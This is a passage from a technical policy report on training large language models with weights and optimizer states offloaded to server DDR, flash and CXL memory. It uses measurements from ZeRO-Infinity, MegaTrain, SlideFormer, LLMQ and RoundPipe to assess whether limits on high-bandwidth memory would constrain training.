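Weights stored on flash have to move to server memory, then to a GPU, and then between GPUs. Doing these steps one at a time would be slow even if each were fast enough on its own. ZeRO-Infinity therefore records the order in which the model uses its weights and fetches them early. While the GPU computes one operation, the software runs the all-gather between GPUs for the next operation, the PCIe transfer for the second one ahead and the flash read for the third. In tests on 64 GPUs, overlapping the steps this way sped up training a lot with small batches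 and very little with large ones.

In a very wide model, even a single weight matrix may not fit on the GPU. At a width of 65,536, the largest matrix and its gradients take up 69 GB, over twice the V100's memory. ZeRO-Infinity splits such a matrix into tiles and fetches, uses and discards them in turn, which gives mathematically the same result. The team tested tiling after breaking up the free GPU memory into 2 GB pieces. The widest layer they could train was 8,192 without tiling and 65,536 with sixteen tiles.

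ZeRO-Infinity needs flash to reach its largest model sizes. On one DGX-2, ZeRO-Offload could train 13 billion parameters, while ZeRO-Infinity could train 70 billion with DDR alone and a trillion with flash. The 70 billion figure is consistent with the server's 1.5 TB of DDR, since that many parameters take up 1.4 TB at 20 bytes each. The server also has 28 TB of flash, which all sixteen GPUs together can read at about 25 GB/s.

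The CPU still performs the optimizer update when the optimizer states are on flash. It reads the states into DDR one chunk at a time, updates each chunk and writes it back while the next one loads.

ZeRO-Infinity can also move activation checkpoints to DDR. This slowed training by a factor of up to 1.2 for narrow models but made almost no difference at widths of 32,768 and above.

### How much bandwidth training needs

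Rajbhandari and colleagues use a simple formula to estimate how much slow memory delays training. It treats the GPU as if it alternated between moving data and computing, with no overlap. Suppose a step needs $C$ operations and the GPU can do $P$ operations per second, so that computing takes $C/P$ seconds. If the GPU does $I$ operations for each byte it moves (the arithmetic intensity), it has to move $C/I$ bytes, which takes $C/(IW)$ seconds at a bandwidth of $W$. The share of time that it spends computing is

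$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{C/P}{C/P + C/(IW)} = \frac{IW}{IW + P}$$

At 50% efficiency in this formula, moving the data takes exactly as long as computing, so a system that overlapped the two perfectly would run at full speed.

The intensity depends on the type of data. If each GPU processes $T$ tokens per step (the sequence length times the batch size per GPU) and the model has $M$ parameters, a step with activation checkpointing takes $8TM$ operations, because the repeated forward pass adds two per parameter and token to the usual six. The GPU loads the weights three times, for the forward pass, its repeat and the backward pass, and sends out the gradients once. Each of these four transfers moves 2 bytes per parameter, for a total of $8M$ bytes, so the intensity for weights and gradients is $T$ operations per byte.

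For the optimizer states, the system reads 16 bytes per parameter and writes 16 back, or $32M$ bytes in total, which gives an intensity of $T/4$. For activation checkpoints, $T$ cancels out because both the data and the computation grow with the batch. Their intensity is $24hc$, where $h$ is the model's width and $c$ is the number of blocks between checkpoints.

The table applies this to a V100 processing 1,024 tokens with a model 8,192 wide and a checkpoint at every block. It sets $P$ to 70 TFLOPS, about what the V100s averaged when the team turned off all communication outside the GPUs.

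| Data moved | Operations per byte | In this example | Bandwidth for 50% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | $T$ | 1,024 | 68 GB/s |
| Optimizer states | $T/4$ | 256 | 273 GB/s |
| Activation checkpoints | $24hc$ | 196,608 | 0.4 GB/s |

At a bandwidth of 70 GB/s for weights and gradients, $IW$ is $7.2 \times 10^{13}$ and $P$ is $7.0 \times 10^{13}$, so the efficiency is about 51%. Checkpoints need so little bandwidth that almost any memory is fast enough.

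Newer GPUs compute much faster, and their PCIe links haven't kept up. For a GPU that sustains 400 TFLOPS over a 64 GB/s PCIe 5.0 link, 50% efficiency requires

$$T = \frac{P}{W} = \frac{400 \times 10^{12}}{64 \times 10^{9}} = 6{,}250 \text{ tokens}$$

and 90% requires nine times as many, or about 56,000. The gap between the two figures shows how much overlap is worth. With perfect overlap, 6,250 tokens per GPU would be enough for full speed, and without any, 56,000 tokens would still leave the GPU idle a tenth of the time. Either number is feasible in pre-training, where a single sequence is often 4,000 or 8,000 tokens long.

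Parallel loading makes this easier. If eight GPUs in a server each fetch an eighth of the weights, PCIe stops being a bottleneck at around 780 tokens per GPU. But this works only if the GPUs can exchange weights at about 500 GB/s. GPUs connected only by PCIe gain much less, because they have to exchange the weights over the same slow links.

### Where real systems fall short of the formula

The formula gives the hardware's limit, and software can fall far short of it. Lian and colleagues, who built SuperOffload, applied the formula to the GH200, whose link to server memory carries 450 GB/s each way. They calculated that four sequences of 1,024 tokens should give over 60% efficiency. When they ran ZeRO-Infinity there with eight sequences and all the offloaded data in server memory, it stayed below 50 TFLOPS, about 5% of the GPU's peak. They attribute this to ZeRO-Infinity's small transfers,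 which can slow the link to 50 GB/s.

Large batches also help ZeRO-Infinity less than the formula implies. A GPU often can't hold the activations of a large batch, so it splits the batch into micro-batches, runs them one after another and adds up their gradients before a single update. This method, called gradient accumulation, spreads the work of the optimizer update over more tokens. But ZeRO-Infinity runs each micro-batch through the whole model before starting the next, so it must reload all the weights for each one. For weights, $T$ is therefore the size of the micro-batch.

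*GreedySnake* (Yin and Qian, 2025) avoids this by taking all the micro-batches through one layer before moving to the next. The GPU then loads each layer once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, however many micro-batches there are. It also keeps the layer's accumulated gradients in its own memory, whereas ZeRO-Infinity moves them in and out for every micro-batch. Yin and Qian calculate that for a 65-billion-parameter model with eight micro-batches, the new order cuts weight and gradient traffic from about 6 TB to 0.5 TB. It moves more activation checkpoints, but in their example, a micro-batch's checkpoint has only a sixth as many numbers as the layer has weights.

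On A100 GPUs, this was 1.9 to 2.5 times as fast as ZeRO-Infinity. Yin and Qian also trained a 175-billion-parameter model on four A100s at 128 TFLOPS each, about 41% of the GPU's peak. The model states need 2.8 TB, but the four GPUs had 160 GB of HBM in total and the server had 400 GB of DDR, so most of the data was on flash. With the 65-billion-parameter model, moving all the training data to flash gave a similar top speed but required a larger batch. The training loss of a 30-billion-parameter model was close to that with ZeRO-Infinity.

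Mixture-of-experts models are harder to stream. The formula assumes that every token uses every weight, but each token in DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of the main model's 671 billion parameters. (NVIDIA's total of 685 billion includes an extra module for multi-token prediction.) A large batch still needs nearly all the experts, so the GPU must load about 18 times as much data for the same amount of computation. This raises the 6,250 tokens in the example above to about 113,000. Some systems avoid sending weights to the GPU by doing part of the computation on the CPU. *OOM* (2026) cites KTransformers-FineTune, which computes the experts there.

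### The 512-GPU tests of 2021

Rajbhandari and colleagues ran their largest tests on 32 DGX-2 servers, which together have 512 V100s, 16 TB of HBM, 48 TB of DDR and about 900 TB of flash. The runs with 5, 10 and 20 trillion parameters kept weights and optimizer states on flash and also used model parallelism. Throughput was 43 TFLOPS per GPU at 10 trillion parameters and 34 at 20 trillion, about half of the achievable 70 TFLOPS. The largest model that fitted had 32 trillion parameters. Microsoft's announcement blog post, *ZeRO-Infinity and DeepSpeed*, describes this size as measured and anything larger as a projection.

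The drop at 20 trillion parameters came from a shortage of server memory (DDR). Activation checkpoints filled it, leaving room for an average of only 1.25 sequences per GPU, and a batch that small lowers arithmetic intensity. According to the team, flash was fast enough, since the 10-trillion-parameter run also used it.

DDR alone could not have held any of these models. At 20 bytes per parameter, 48 TB of DDR is enough for 2.4 trillion parameters. This is consistent with DeepSpeed's figure of 2 trillion trainable parameters for ZeRO-3 Offload on 512 GPUs without flash.

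It is less clear where the trillion-parameter model was stored. The paper lists the model's weights and optimizer states as held in GPU memory, but by its own count they need 20 TB, more than the cluster's total HBM, so some of that data was probably in server memory. DeepSpeed reports 49 TFLOPS per GPU for a model of the same size with ZeRO-3 Offload, so DDR seems to have been good enough at this scale.

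A smaller test may matter more for memory controls. ZeRO-Infinity trained the trillion-parameter model on 64 V100s at 44 TFLOPS each. Together, those GPUs had 2 TB of HBM, a tenth of what the model states needed. Keeping everything in HBM, the usual method at the time, took 800 V100s just to fit a model of that size.

These were all throughput tests, and none produced a finished model. At 34 TFLOPS per GPU, a single step of the 20-trillion-parameter model takes over an hour. Training it on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3 used, would take at least 65 years on the same cluster, and a model of that size would normally need far more text. Microsoft acknowledged that training a 30-trillion-parameter model to completion on 512 V100s was "very challenging" and might require 100 times the computing power and interconnect bandwidth.

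### Does training still need HBM?

Rajbhandari and colleagues conclude that training no longer has to fit in "ultra-fast but expensive and limited memory like HBM2". Their tests support this for capacity, but they don't show that training can do without HBM's bandwidth, because every GPU had 32 GB of HBM and computed from it once a layer's weights had arrived. The formula also leaves out most of the activations, because the GPU recreates them from the checkpoints and uses them without sending them over PCIe.

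The paper also estimates what ZeRO-Infinity would need on future hardware, for a cluster of 512 accelerators:

| Achievable speed per accelerator | Slow-memory bandwidth per accelerator | Bandwidth between accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 70 TFLOPS (V100) | 3 GB/s | 70 GB/s |
| 700 TFLOPS | 30 GB/s | 700 GB/s |
| 7,000 TFLOPS | 300 GB/s | 7,000 GB/s |

Optimizer states need only 3 GB/s per GPU because the cluster updates each parameter once per step and all the servers share that work. With 2,048 tokens per GPU, ZeRO-Infinity needs nearly 1.5 TB/s in total for these states, since it can't overlap the update with the other passes and so has to aim for 90% efficiency. Divided among 512 GPUs, that comes to 3 GB/s each.

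This low figure depends on a large batch: 512 GPUs, each processing 2,048 tokens, handle about a million tokens per step. With a batch of 10,000 tokens, each GPU would need around 300 GB/s. A developer with few GPUs can still use a million-token batch through gradient accumulation, but each step takes correspondingly longer.

The links between GPUs need more bandwidth than the links to slow memory. Every GPU needs all the weights, so adding GPUs doesn't reduce how much each one must receive. For a GPU that sustains 400 TFLOPS, the table implies about 17 GB/s from slow memory and 400 GB/s between GPUs. An ordinary PCIe 5.0 link easily provides the first but less than a sixth of the second. ZeRO-Infinity makes a developer less dependent on HBM capacity but more dependent on fast interconnects, which an agreement could also restrict.

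Such a restriction would also leave a gap, because the 70 GB/s in the first row assumes only 1,024 tokens per GPU. With 6,250 tokens, the 400-TFLOPS GPU would need only 64 GB/s. Newer systems also organise the data differently. *SlideDP* (2026) notes that splitting model states across GPUs adds communication between them, and proposes keeping the main copy in server memory and loading onto the GPUs only what the current computation needs.

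### When server memory runs out

Many GPU servers have less DDR than offload needs. According to *MLP-Offload* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2025), host memory is typically only twice the combined memory of the GPUs. If the 16-bit weights fill the HBM, the server has 4 bytes of DDR for each parameter. The optimizer states and 32-bit weights need 12, so the remaining 8 bytes have to go to flash.

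Maurya and colleagues measured how much offloading slows training on servers with four GPUs and 512 GB of DDR. A training step for a 20-billion-parameter model took 0.4 seconds with everything in HBM, 3.7 seconds with the optimizer states in DDR and 67 seconds with them on flash. For a 40-billion-parameter model on four H100s, a step with flash took 242 seconds, including 213 seconds for the update. When the optimizer states were on flash, reading and writing them accounted for 99% of the update time.

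These slowdowns look far worse than Rajbhandari and colleagues' results, mainly because the batches were tiny. By default, each GPU processed a single sequence of 2,048 tokens. At 400 TFLOPS each, four H100s would need about 105 seconds to process a large batch of a million tokens with the 20-billion-parameter model. If most of the added time comes from the update, which happens once per step, DDR would lengthen that step by about 3% and an ordinary server's flash by about 60%, which is still a serious slowdown.

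MLP-Offload, the system that Maurya and colleagues built, makes flash less of a handicap:

- It also stores optimizer states on the computing centre's shared file system, so that it can read from both places at once.
- It lets only one process at a time use each storage device, because competing requests slow each other down.
- It reverses the order of the update at every step, so it starts with the data that is still in DDR from the previous step.
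- It keeps gradients in DDR as 16-bit numbers, whereas DeepSpeed writes them to flash as 32-bit numbers.

Together, these changes made training about 2.5 times as fast as in DeepSpeed's version with flash. Training was still at least 40% faster when gradient accumulation raised the batch to about a million tokens, which suggests that flash was slowing DeepSpeed down even at that size.

Maurya and colleagues also compared training on different numbers of GPUs. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 80 A100s with 40 GB each if everything stays in HBM, and each step takes 24 seconds. With a tenth as many GPUs, a step took 168 seconds with DeepSpeed and flash, and about 115 seconds with MLP-Offload. They call the MLP-Offload setup twice as cost-effective as the HBM-only one, which is true only if a step processes the same amount of text in both.

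Current software also wastes some of the memory it has. In the tests on H100 servers, DeepSpeed used 250 to 350 GB of the 512 GB of DDR for its own data structures. *10CACHE* (Afroz, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found that ZeRO-Infinity used only 38% to 74% of the available CPU and GPU memory when fine-tuning models of 10 to 13 billion parameters. The paper's system plans in advance where to put each piece of data and reuses the same buffers throughout training. It keeps those buffers in pinned memory, which the operating system may not move, so the GPU can copy from it directly. In the paper's measurements, this raised the transfer speed from about 10 GB/s to 25 GB/s, and the whole system cut training time by up to half.

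A developer who can't get HBM could buy more DDR, since many servers have room for 2 to 4 TB. If an agreement also limited DDR, the next option would be flash, which costs a small fraction as much per gigabyte as DDR. Flash isn't DRAM, so a rule that covered only DRAM wouldn't apply to it.

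## MegaTrain: large models on one GPU, including GPUs without HBM

ZeRO-Infinity can keep a whole model in server memory, but Microsoft designed it for clusters, and on a single GPU it often runs far below the speed the hardware allows. MegaTrain (2026) is a training system built for a single GPU. It grew out of the system that Yuan, Sun and Ye presented in *Horizon-LM* (2026), and the two share most of their design and many of their measurements.

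MegaTrain keeps the only permanent copy of the weights, gradients and optimizer states in host memory. The GPU holds roughly one layer at a time and discards it after use, so the next training step needs nothing left on the GPU. Most offload systems instead keep the working copy of the model on the GPU and use host memory for what doesn't fit.

### One step, layer by layer

A training step goes as follows:

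1. The CPU sends the first layer's 16-bit weights to the GPU, which runs the batch through that layer and drops the weights. It does the same for every later layer.
2. Every few layers, the GPU saves a checkpoint of its activations.
3. After computing the loss, the GPU takes the layers in reverse, one block (the layers between two checkpoints) at a time, and reruns each block's forward pass before its backward pass.
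4. The weights of each layer in the block arrive again, and the GPU computes that layer's gradients and sends them to host memory straight away.
5. The CPU runs Adam on the weights in host memory. The optimizer states never leave it.

Weights therefore cross the link up to three times per step and gradients once, as in ZeRO-Infinity with checkpointing. Yuan and colleagues count the weights only once in their traffic estimate, which looks too low for their algorithm.

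Standard training software can't easily work this way. It records every operation of the forward pass in a graph, then follows the graph backwards to compute gradients. This requires weights and activations to stay where they were. Instead of using such a graph, MegaTrain keeps a few layer templates on the GPU, which contain the operations but no weights, and attaches each layer's weights to a template as they arrive.

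The GPU memory that MegaTrain needs depends on the model's largest layer, however many layers there are. In slightly different notation, the limit in *Horizon-LM* is

$$\text{GPU memory} \le c_1 L_{\max} + c_2\,k\,A_{\max} + S$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the size of the largest layer's weights, $A_{\max}$ the activations and working space for one layer, $k$ the number of layers between checkpoints and $S$ a fixed workspace. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ allow for spare buffers. A 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family has 80 layers of about 0.88 billion parameters each, or 1.8 GB in 16 bits. Two buffers of that size fit easily on a gaming card.

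The team checked this on a GH200 by stacking more layers of the same width, from 28 up to 180. The model grew from 7.6 to 43 billion parameters, while the memory set aside for layers on the GPU stayed at 3.8 GB. Speed fell by a fifth, from 284 to 227 TFLOPS. DeepSpeed's ZeRO-3 Offload had dropped to 43 TFLOPS at 84 layers and ran out of memory beyond that. MegaTrain's advantage is mostly for deep models, though. With only four layers, PyTorch's own offloading was faster than MegaTrain until the layers were more than three times as wide as the original model's.

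### Hiding the transfers

Streaming is fast only if the GPU rarely waits for weights. MegaTrain uses double buffering, with two buffers on the GPU, each large enough for any layer. While the GPU computes layer 1 from the first buffer, the weights of layer 2 arrive in the second. Layer 3 then overwrites layer 1 while the GPU computes layer 2. Gradients travel back to host memory in a separate queue.

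For this to work, each layer must arrive before the GPU finishes the previous one:

$$\frac{L_i}{W} \lesssim t_{i-1}$$

Here $L_i$ is the size of layer $i$ in bytes, $W$ is the bandwidth of the link and $t_{i-1}$ is the time the GPU spends computing the previous layer. If all layers are the same size, this reduces to the threshold for perfect overlap in ZeRO-Infinity's efficiency formula. The batch needs at least $P/W$ tokens, where $P$ is the number of operations the GPU does per second.

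The team's smallest machine easily passes this test. It has an RTX 3090, a 2020 gaming card, on a PCIe 3.0 link that carries 16 GB/s each way. The card did about 40 trillion operations per second on a 14-billion-parameter model, counting the repeated forward pass, so it needed at least 2,500 tokens per batch. Each batch had 24,576, in three sequences of 8,192. A layer took about 0.035 seconds to arrive and 0.34 seconds to compute, so even this slow link was idle most of the time.

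In a separate test, turning off double buffering cut speed from 266 to 183 TFLOPS. Removing the pool of buffers for outgoing gradients cut speed only to 258 TFLOPS.

To make transfers efficient, MegaTrain stores each layer's weights as one continuous block and sends them in a single large transfer, where conventional software may make hundreds of small ones. It first copies the block into pinned memory, which lets the transfer reach about 26 of the 32 GB/s that PCIe 4.0 offers. MegaTrain pins only a few staging buffers, because pinning the whole model would tie up too much of the server's memory.

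There is a second condition, for the CPU. In *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026), a similar system called SlideFormer updates each layer as soon as its gradients arrive, while the GPU works on the next layer back. The backward pass through a layer must then last at least as long as sending out one layer's gradients and updating its weights:

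$$t_{\text{backward}} \ge t_{\text{gradients out}} + t_{\text{update}}$$

Yang and Wen timed this for a 14-billion-parameter model on a PC with an RTX 4090 and DDR5. With 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the backward pass through one layer took 340 milliseconds, long enough to cover the gradient transfer (25 milliseconds) and the update (195). With 16 sequences, the backward pass took 170 milliseconds and the transfer and update took 197, so the GPU had to wait briefly. From these timings, it would take about 2,400 tokens to hide the transfer alone and about 21,000 to hide the update as well, so on a desktop PC the CPU and its DDR are a tighter limit than PCIe.

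*CTRL* (2026) provides a more recent check from a reinforcement learning system that also keeps its training state in host memory. When the system trained a 14-billion-parameter model on four H100s, weights streamed to each GPU at 5.1 GB/s, only 8% of the PCIe link's capacity. The GPU passes took 52.1 of the 56.7 seconds in the training phase, and the CPU's work added 3.8 seconds.

### Results by machine

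The largest model that MegaTrain trained was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has 120 billion parameters, on one H200 with 1.5 TB of host memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, the model states take 1.44 TB, so they only just fit. At the usual 16 bytes, they would take 1.92 TB and wouldn't fit. GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token requires far less computation than in an ordinary model of that size. The largest model in these tests in which every token uses every parameter had 72 billion parameters.

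The next table gives MegaTrain's speed on the team's other machines, based on six operations per parameter per token, which excludes the repeated forward pass.

| GPU | Device memory | Host memory | Link, each way | Model size | TFLOPS | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH200 | 96 GB HBM3 | about 500 GB LPDDR | 450 GB/s | 14 billion | 264 | 27% |
| A100 | 80 GB HBM2e | 600 GB DDR4 | 32 GB/s | 32 billion | 114 | 37% |
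| RTX A6000 | 48 GB GDDR6 | 251 GB DDR4 | 32 GB/s | 14 billion | 57 | 37% |
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB GDDR6X | 251 GB DDR4 | 16 GB/s | 14 billion | 30 | 21% |

The 21% figure for the RTX 3090 is probably too low. MegaTrain calculates it from a peak of 142 TFLOPS, Nvidia's figure for adding up results in 16 bits. Training normally adds them up in 32 bits, which this card does at half the speed, so its share of the relevant peak is about 42%.

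The A100 result is the most relevant to ordinary servers because that machine has DDR4 and a standard PCIe link. Yuan and colleagues also ran ZeRO-3 with CPU offload on it. ZeRO-3 reached 10 TFLOPS on a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 122 for MegaTrain, and ran out of memory at 32 billion parameters. Since the hardware was identical, the twelvefold gap reflects the older software more than DDR, and slow ZeRO-3 results on one GPU are weak evidence that server memory is too slow.

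The memory figures are harder to reconcile. The stated minimum is 12 bytes per parameter, but Yuan and colleagues list about 327 GB of host memory for a 32-billion-parameter model, or about 10 bytes per parameter. MegaTrain might reach that by not storing a full set of gradients. The RTX 3090 run used only 104 GB for 14.8 billion parameters, or about 7 bytes each, which isn't enough for 16-bit weights and Adam's 32-bit averages. That run may have kept the averages in 16 bits. The workstation had room for all 12 bytes per parameter, so the model would fit either way, but the full layout would slow the CPU update.

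The accuracy tests don't settle whether training suffers without a 32-bit copy of the weights. The team further trained existing models on about 276,500 maths problems. A 14-billion-parameter model went from 38% to 92.5% correct on held-out problems, within 0.2 percentage points of DeepSpeed's systems. That suggests the software computes the right gradients. But this was a short fine-tuning run, and lost updates would be more of a concern over the hundreds of thousands of steps in a long pre-training run.

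SlideFormer reaches 12 bytes per parameter while keeping the 32-bit weights. It stores these weights and Adam's two averages for every layer, but all layers share one small buffer for gradients and another for 16-bit weights. If the CPU uses up each layer's gradients immediately, though, the system can't easily accumulate them over several batches or clip them by their combined size.

### GPUs without HBM

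Of the machines in the table, the RTX 3090 matters most for a memory control because it has no HBM. The machine held the model states in DDR4, and the card used GDDR6X where a data-centre GPU uses HBM. It trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 341 tokens per second. Holding all of that model's states in device memory would take 236 GB, about ten times what the card has.

Three other groups have had similar results with GDDR cards, so the finding doesn't depend on one team's software. SlideFormer trained models of up to 24 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 in a PC with 256 GB of DDR5, with almost no loss of speed. At 12 bytes per parameter, a model that size needs 288 GB, so some of the data was probably on flash. SlideFormer also ran at over 95% of peak performance on an AMD gaming card with 20 GB.

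Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, got much higher speeds by doing most multiplications with 8-bit numbers. One RTX 4090 trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 2,000 tokens per second, or 1,300 with 16-bit numbers. A mid-range RTX 5060 Ti with 16 GB trained a 7-billion-parameter model at 1,400 tokens per second, with about 54 GB of data in host memory.

LLMQ keeps host memory use that low by storing the weights and both of Adam's averages in 16 bits. To avoid losing small updates, it rounds 32-bit results up or down at random, with odds that make the result correct on average. For example, ordinary rounding would lose an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1. Random rounding instead raises the weight to 1.008 about one time in eight, so over many steps the updates add up to roughly the right total.

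These systems mostly use one GPU. In a server with several gaming cards, the cards exchange data over PCIe, which greatly slows ZeRO-Infinity's method because every card needs every weight from the others. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which this communication took about 70% of training time.

RoundPipe avoids the exchange by treating the cards as interchangeable. It divides the model into stages of one or a few layers, which the cards run in turn. The first card fetches the first stage from host memory, runs the batch through it and writes the resulting activations back to host memory. The second card reads those activations and applies the second stage, and the remaining stages follow the same pattern. RoundPipe splits the batch into parts so that all the cards can work at the same time. Each layer's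 weights go to only one card per pass, and the cards never send weights to each other.

On a server with eight RTX 4090s and 800 GB of DDR4, RoundPipe did full-parameter training of models with up to 32 billion parameters, and its speed rose almost in proportion to the number of GPUs. Luo and colleagues compared this with the best existing software on eight A800s, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of HBM. The 4090s reached at least 76% of the A800s' throughput on every model, and their server cost $2.32 an hour to rent, compared with $8.16 for the A800 server.

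Within one server, ZeRO-Infinity's dependence on fast links between GPUs seems to come from how it divides the work, since RoundPipe needs only PCIe. RoundPipe needs more memory, about 20 bytes per parameter, so the 32-billion-parameter model took at least 650 GB. Its fastest version applies each update one step late. Without that delay, RoundPipe was still 1.15 to 1.63 times as fast as the best alternative on the same cards.

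GDDR cards also compare well on price. Schultheis and Alistarh list the RTX 4090 at a sixth of an H100's 16-bit speed and a fifteenth of its price, so it provides 2.5 times as much computation per dollar. But it uses nearly four times as much power per operation, and a large run would need far more cards, which would all have to be housed and connected.

### From throughput to training time

If a GPU sustains $F$ useful operations per second on a model with $M$ parameters, it processes $F/6M$ tokens per second. Dividing a trillion tokens by that rate gives the following times:

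| Hardware and system | Model size | Tokens per second | Time for a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, MegaTrain | 14 billion | 341 | 93 years |
| RTX A6000, MegaTrain | 14 billion | 641 | 49 years |
| A100, MegaTrain | 32 billion | about 580 | about 54 years |
| GH200, MegaTrain | 14 billion | about 3,000 | about 11 years |
| GH200, MegaTrain | 7 billion | about 6,200 | about 5 years |
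| RTX 4090, LLMQ (8-bit) | 14 billion | 2,000 | 16 years |
| Four RTX 4090s, LLMQ (8-bit) | 32 billion | 3,400 | 9 years |

A trillion tokens is modest by current standards. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models, which most of these tests use, on up to 18 trillion.

The RTX 3090 could fine-tune the 14-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, which is plenty for many specialised tasks, in about three and a half days. Yuan and colleagues say they designed their system for this kind of work, not for pre-training. An HBM control would therefore do little to stop someone with a gaming PC from adapting an existing open-weight model of this size, but that PC would not undermine a limit on large pre-training runs.

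Finishing the RTX 3090's 93-year run in three months would take about 370 of these GPUs, if they scaled perfectly. The obstacles would be the number of GPUs and the software and network needed to make them work together. HBM scarcity wouldn't prevent the purchase.

### Many GPUs, long runs and DDR alone

MegaTrain runs on a single GPU and leaves multi-GPU training for future work. RoundPipe runs on eight GPUs in one server, and Luo and colleagues describe how it could extend to several servers but did not test this. Other systems have trained across servers with part of the data in CPU memory. In *TRANSIT* (2026), 16 GPUs trained a 70-billion-parameter model at 433 TFLOPS each, slightly faster per GPU than 24 GPUs without offload.

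None of the MegaTrain, SlideFormer or RoundPipe tests trained a large model from scratch. LLMQ pre-trained a model on up to 30 billion tokens with four RTX 4090s, but the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and would have needed little or no server memory. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes pre-training a model with about 2 billion parameters on a cluster of RTX 5090s, which was also small enough for the cards. So there is good evidence for pre-training small models on GDDR and for fine-tuning larger ones with GDDR and DDR together. Pre-training a large model on many GDDR cards, with its model states in DDR, looks feasible, but it would be a much bigger engineering project than any of those above.

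Like ZeRO-Infinity, these systems all compute from fast device memory. The RTX 3090's GDDR6X has a bandwidth of 936 GB/s, over four times that of the DDR4 in the same workstation.

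## CXL memory cards: more DDR in one server

Offloading works only if the server has enough DDR, and a server has a fixed number of memory slots. Once they are full, a developer can swap the modules for larger ones, which usually cost more per gigabyte, or use CXL (Compute Express Link) to add DRAM through a PCIe slot. Intel and eight other companies launched the CXL standard in 2019.

### How a card joins the server's memory

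A PCIe card can carry its own memory, as every GPU card does, but the CPU can't use it like DDR. CPUs keep copies of recently used data in small, fast caches on the chip, and PCIe has no means of keeping those copies consistent with memory on a card. Programs therefore copy whole blocks of data to and from the card. CXL uses the same slots and wires but adds this consistency. Das Sharma, Blankenship and Berger (2023), in *An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect*, describe its three sub-protocols:

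- CXL.io works much like PCIe. The server uses it to find and configure the device and to transfer blocks of data.
- CXL.cache lets a device keep copies of the server's memory in its own cache.
- CXL.mem lets the CPU read and write memory on the device with the same instructions that it uses for DDR.

The CXL standard sorts devices by the protocols they use. Type 1 devices, such as some network cards, use CXL.io and CXL.cache. Type 2 devices are accelerators with their own memory, such as GPUs, and use CXL.io, CXL.cache and CXL.mem. Memory cards are Type 3 and use CXL.io and CXL.mem. Later versions of CXL added switches that let several servers share memory, but a card in a single server doesn't need one.

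The operating system treats a CXL memory card as a NUMA node without a CPU. NUMA (non-uniform memory access) is how a server with two processors tracks which memory is close to which processor, and a node is normally one processor with its memory. *Demystifying CXL Memory with Genuine CXL-Ready Systems and Devices* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) notes that a CXL card has no processor cores or caches. Existing programs can use the card's memory without changes, and either the operating system or the program decides what to store there. The server's CPU must support CXL, and Intel's Sapphire Rapids and AMD's Genoa were among the first server CPUs that did.

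CXL also needs fewer CPU pins than DDR. A DDR5 channel carries about 50 GB/s over about 200 signal pins, while a full-width PCIe 5.0 port carries 128 GB/s over 64, or about eight times as much per pin. Das Sharma and colleagues give the port's bandwidth as 256 GB/s, which is twice the actual figure.

### Slower than DDR, and much slower than HBM

*Next-Gen Computing Systems with Compute Express Link* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives typical latencies (the delay before data starts to arrive) of 80 to 140 nanoseconds for DDR and 170 to 250 for CXL memory. In a server with two CPUs, latency also depends on which CPU is using the card. One test cited in the paper measured 256 nanoseconds from the CPU that the card was attached to and 485 from the other. Berger, Kumar and colleagues, in *CXL in Cloud Practice*, attribute most of the latency to the CPU and the DRAM rather than the CXL protocol,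 and consider memory cards viable on today's hardware.

The next table includes measurements from *Vistara*, by Gholkar, Stojkovic and colleagues, of a server that Meta uses in production. The server's CXL cards contain old DDR4 and use only half the width of a PCIe slot, so they are slower than a new card could be.

| Memory | Latency | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| HBM in one H200 | no better than DDR | 4,800 GB/s |
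| DDR5 in Meta's server (twelve channels) | 130 ns | 497 GB/s |
| One CXL card in a full-width PCIe 5.0 slot | 170–250 ns | up to 64 GB/s each way |
| Two CXL cards with DDR4 in Meta's server | 250 ns | 48 GB/s |
| Flash | 10,000–40,000 ns | 5–14 GB/s |

A CXL card has about twice the latency of DDR, which is still far below that of flash. Its bandwidth is roughly that of one additional DDR5 channel. *TRACE* (Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues, 2025) puts the bandwidth of one HBM3E stack at about 1 TB/s. Matching that would take about sixteen full-width CXL cards, and an H200 has several stacks.

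GPUs can't get even this bandwidth directly. Chen and colleagues note the lack of accelerators that support CXL, so data has to travel from the CXL card to the CPU and then over the GPU's own PCIe link, which the GPU also uses to reach the rest of host memory.

### Fine-tuning with CXL memory

Liaw and Chen (2025), in *Analysis and Optimized CXL-Attached Memory Allocation for Long-Context LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested how well offloaded training works with such cards. Their server had one Intel CPU, 512 GB of DDR5 and two H100s with 80 GB of HBM each. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 12 billion parameters using DeepSpeed's version of ZeRO-Offload, configured to also keep the weights and activation checkpoints in server memory. The baseline used only local DDR5. The CXL runs used 128 GB of local DDR5 plus 512 GB of CXL memory, on either one card or two.

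By their count, the CPU's memory has to hold 20 bytes per parameter, or 240 GB for the larger, 12-billion-parameter model. Activation checkpoints need additional memory, which grows with the length of the text. If each of the two GPUs processes five sequences of 32,000 tokens, the larger model's checkpoints add about 134 GB. Fine-tuning on long documents can therefore fill a server's DDR even when the model is small.

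Liaw and Chen first measured the optimizer update and the transfers to the GPUs separately. The CPU's Adam update took nearly four times as long with its data on the CXL card as with its data in DDR. The slowdown appeared only above about 20 million parameters, or 320 MB of data, probably because the CPU's caches hold much of a smaller set. Bandwidth is probably a large part of the cause. The four DDR5 modules can deliver 205 GB/s if each has its own channel, against 64 GB/s each way for the card. Liaw and Chen attribute the slowdown to the card's latency, but this is only about twice DDR's, and the CPU can fetch data ahead of time because the update reads memory in order.

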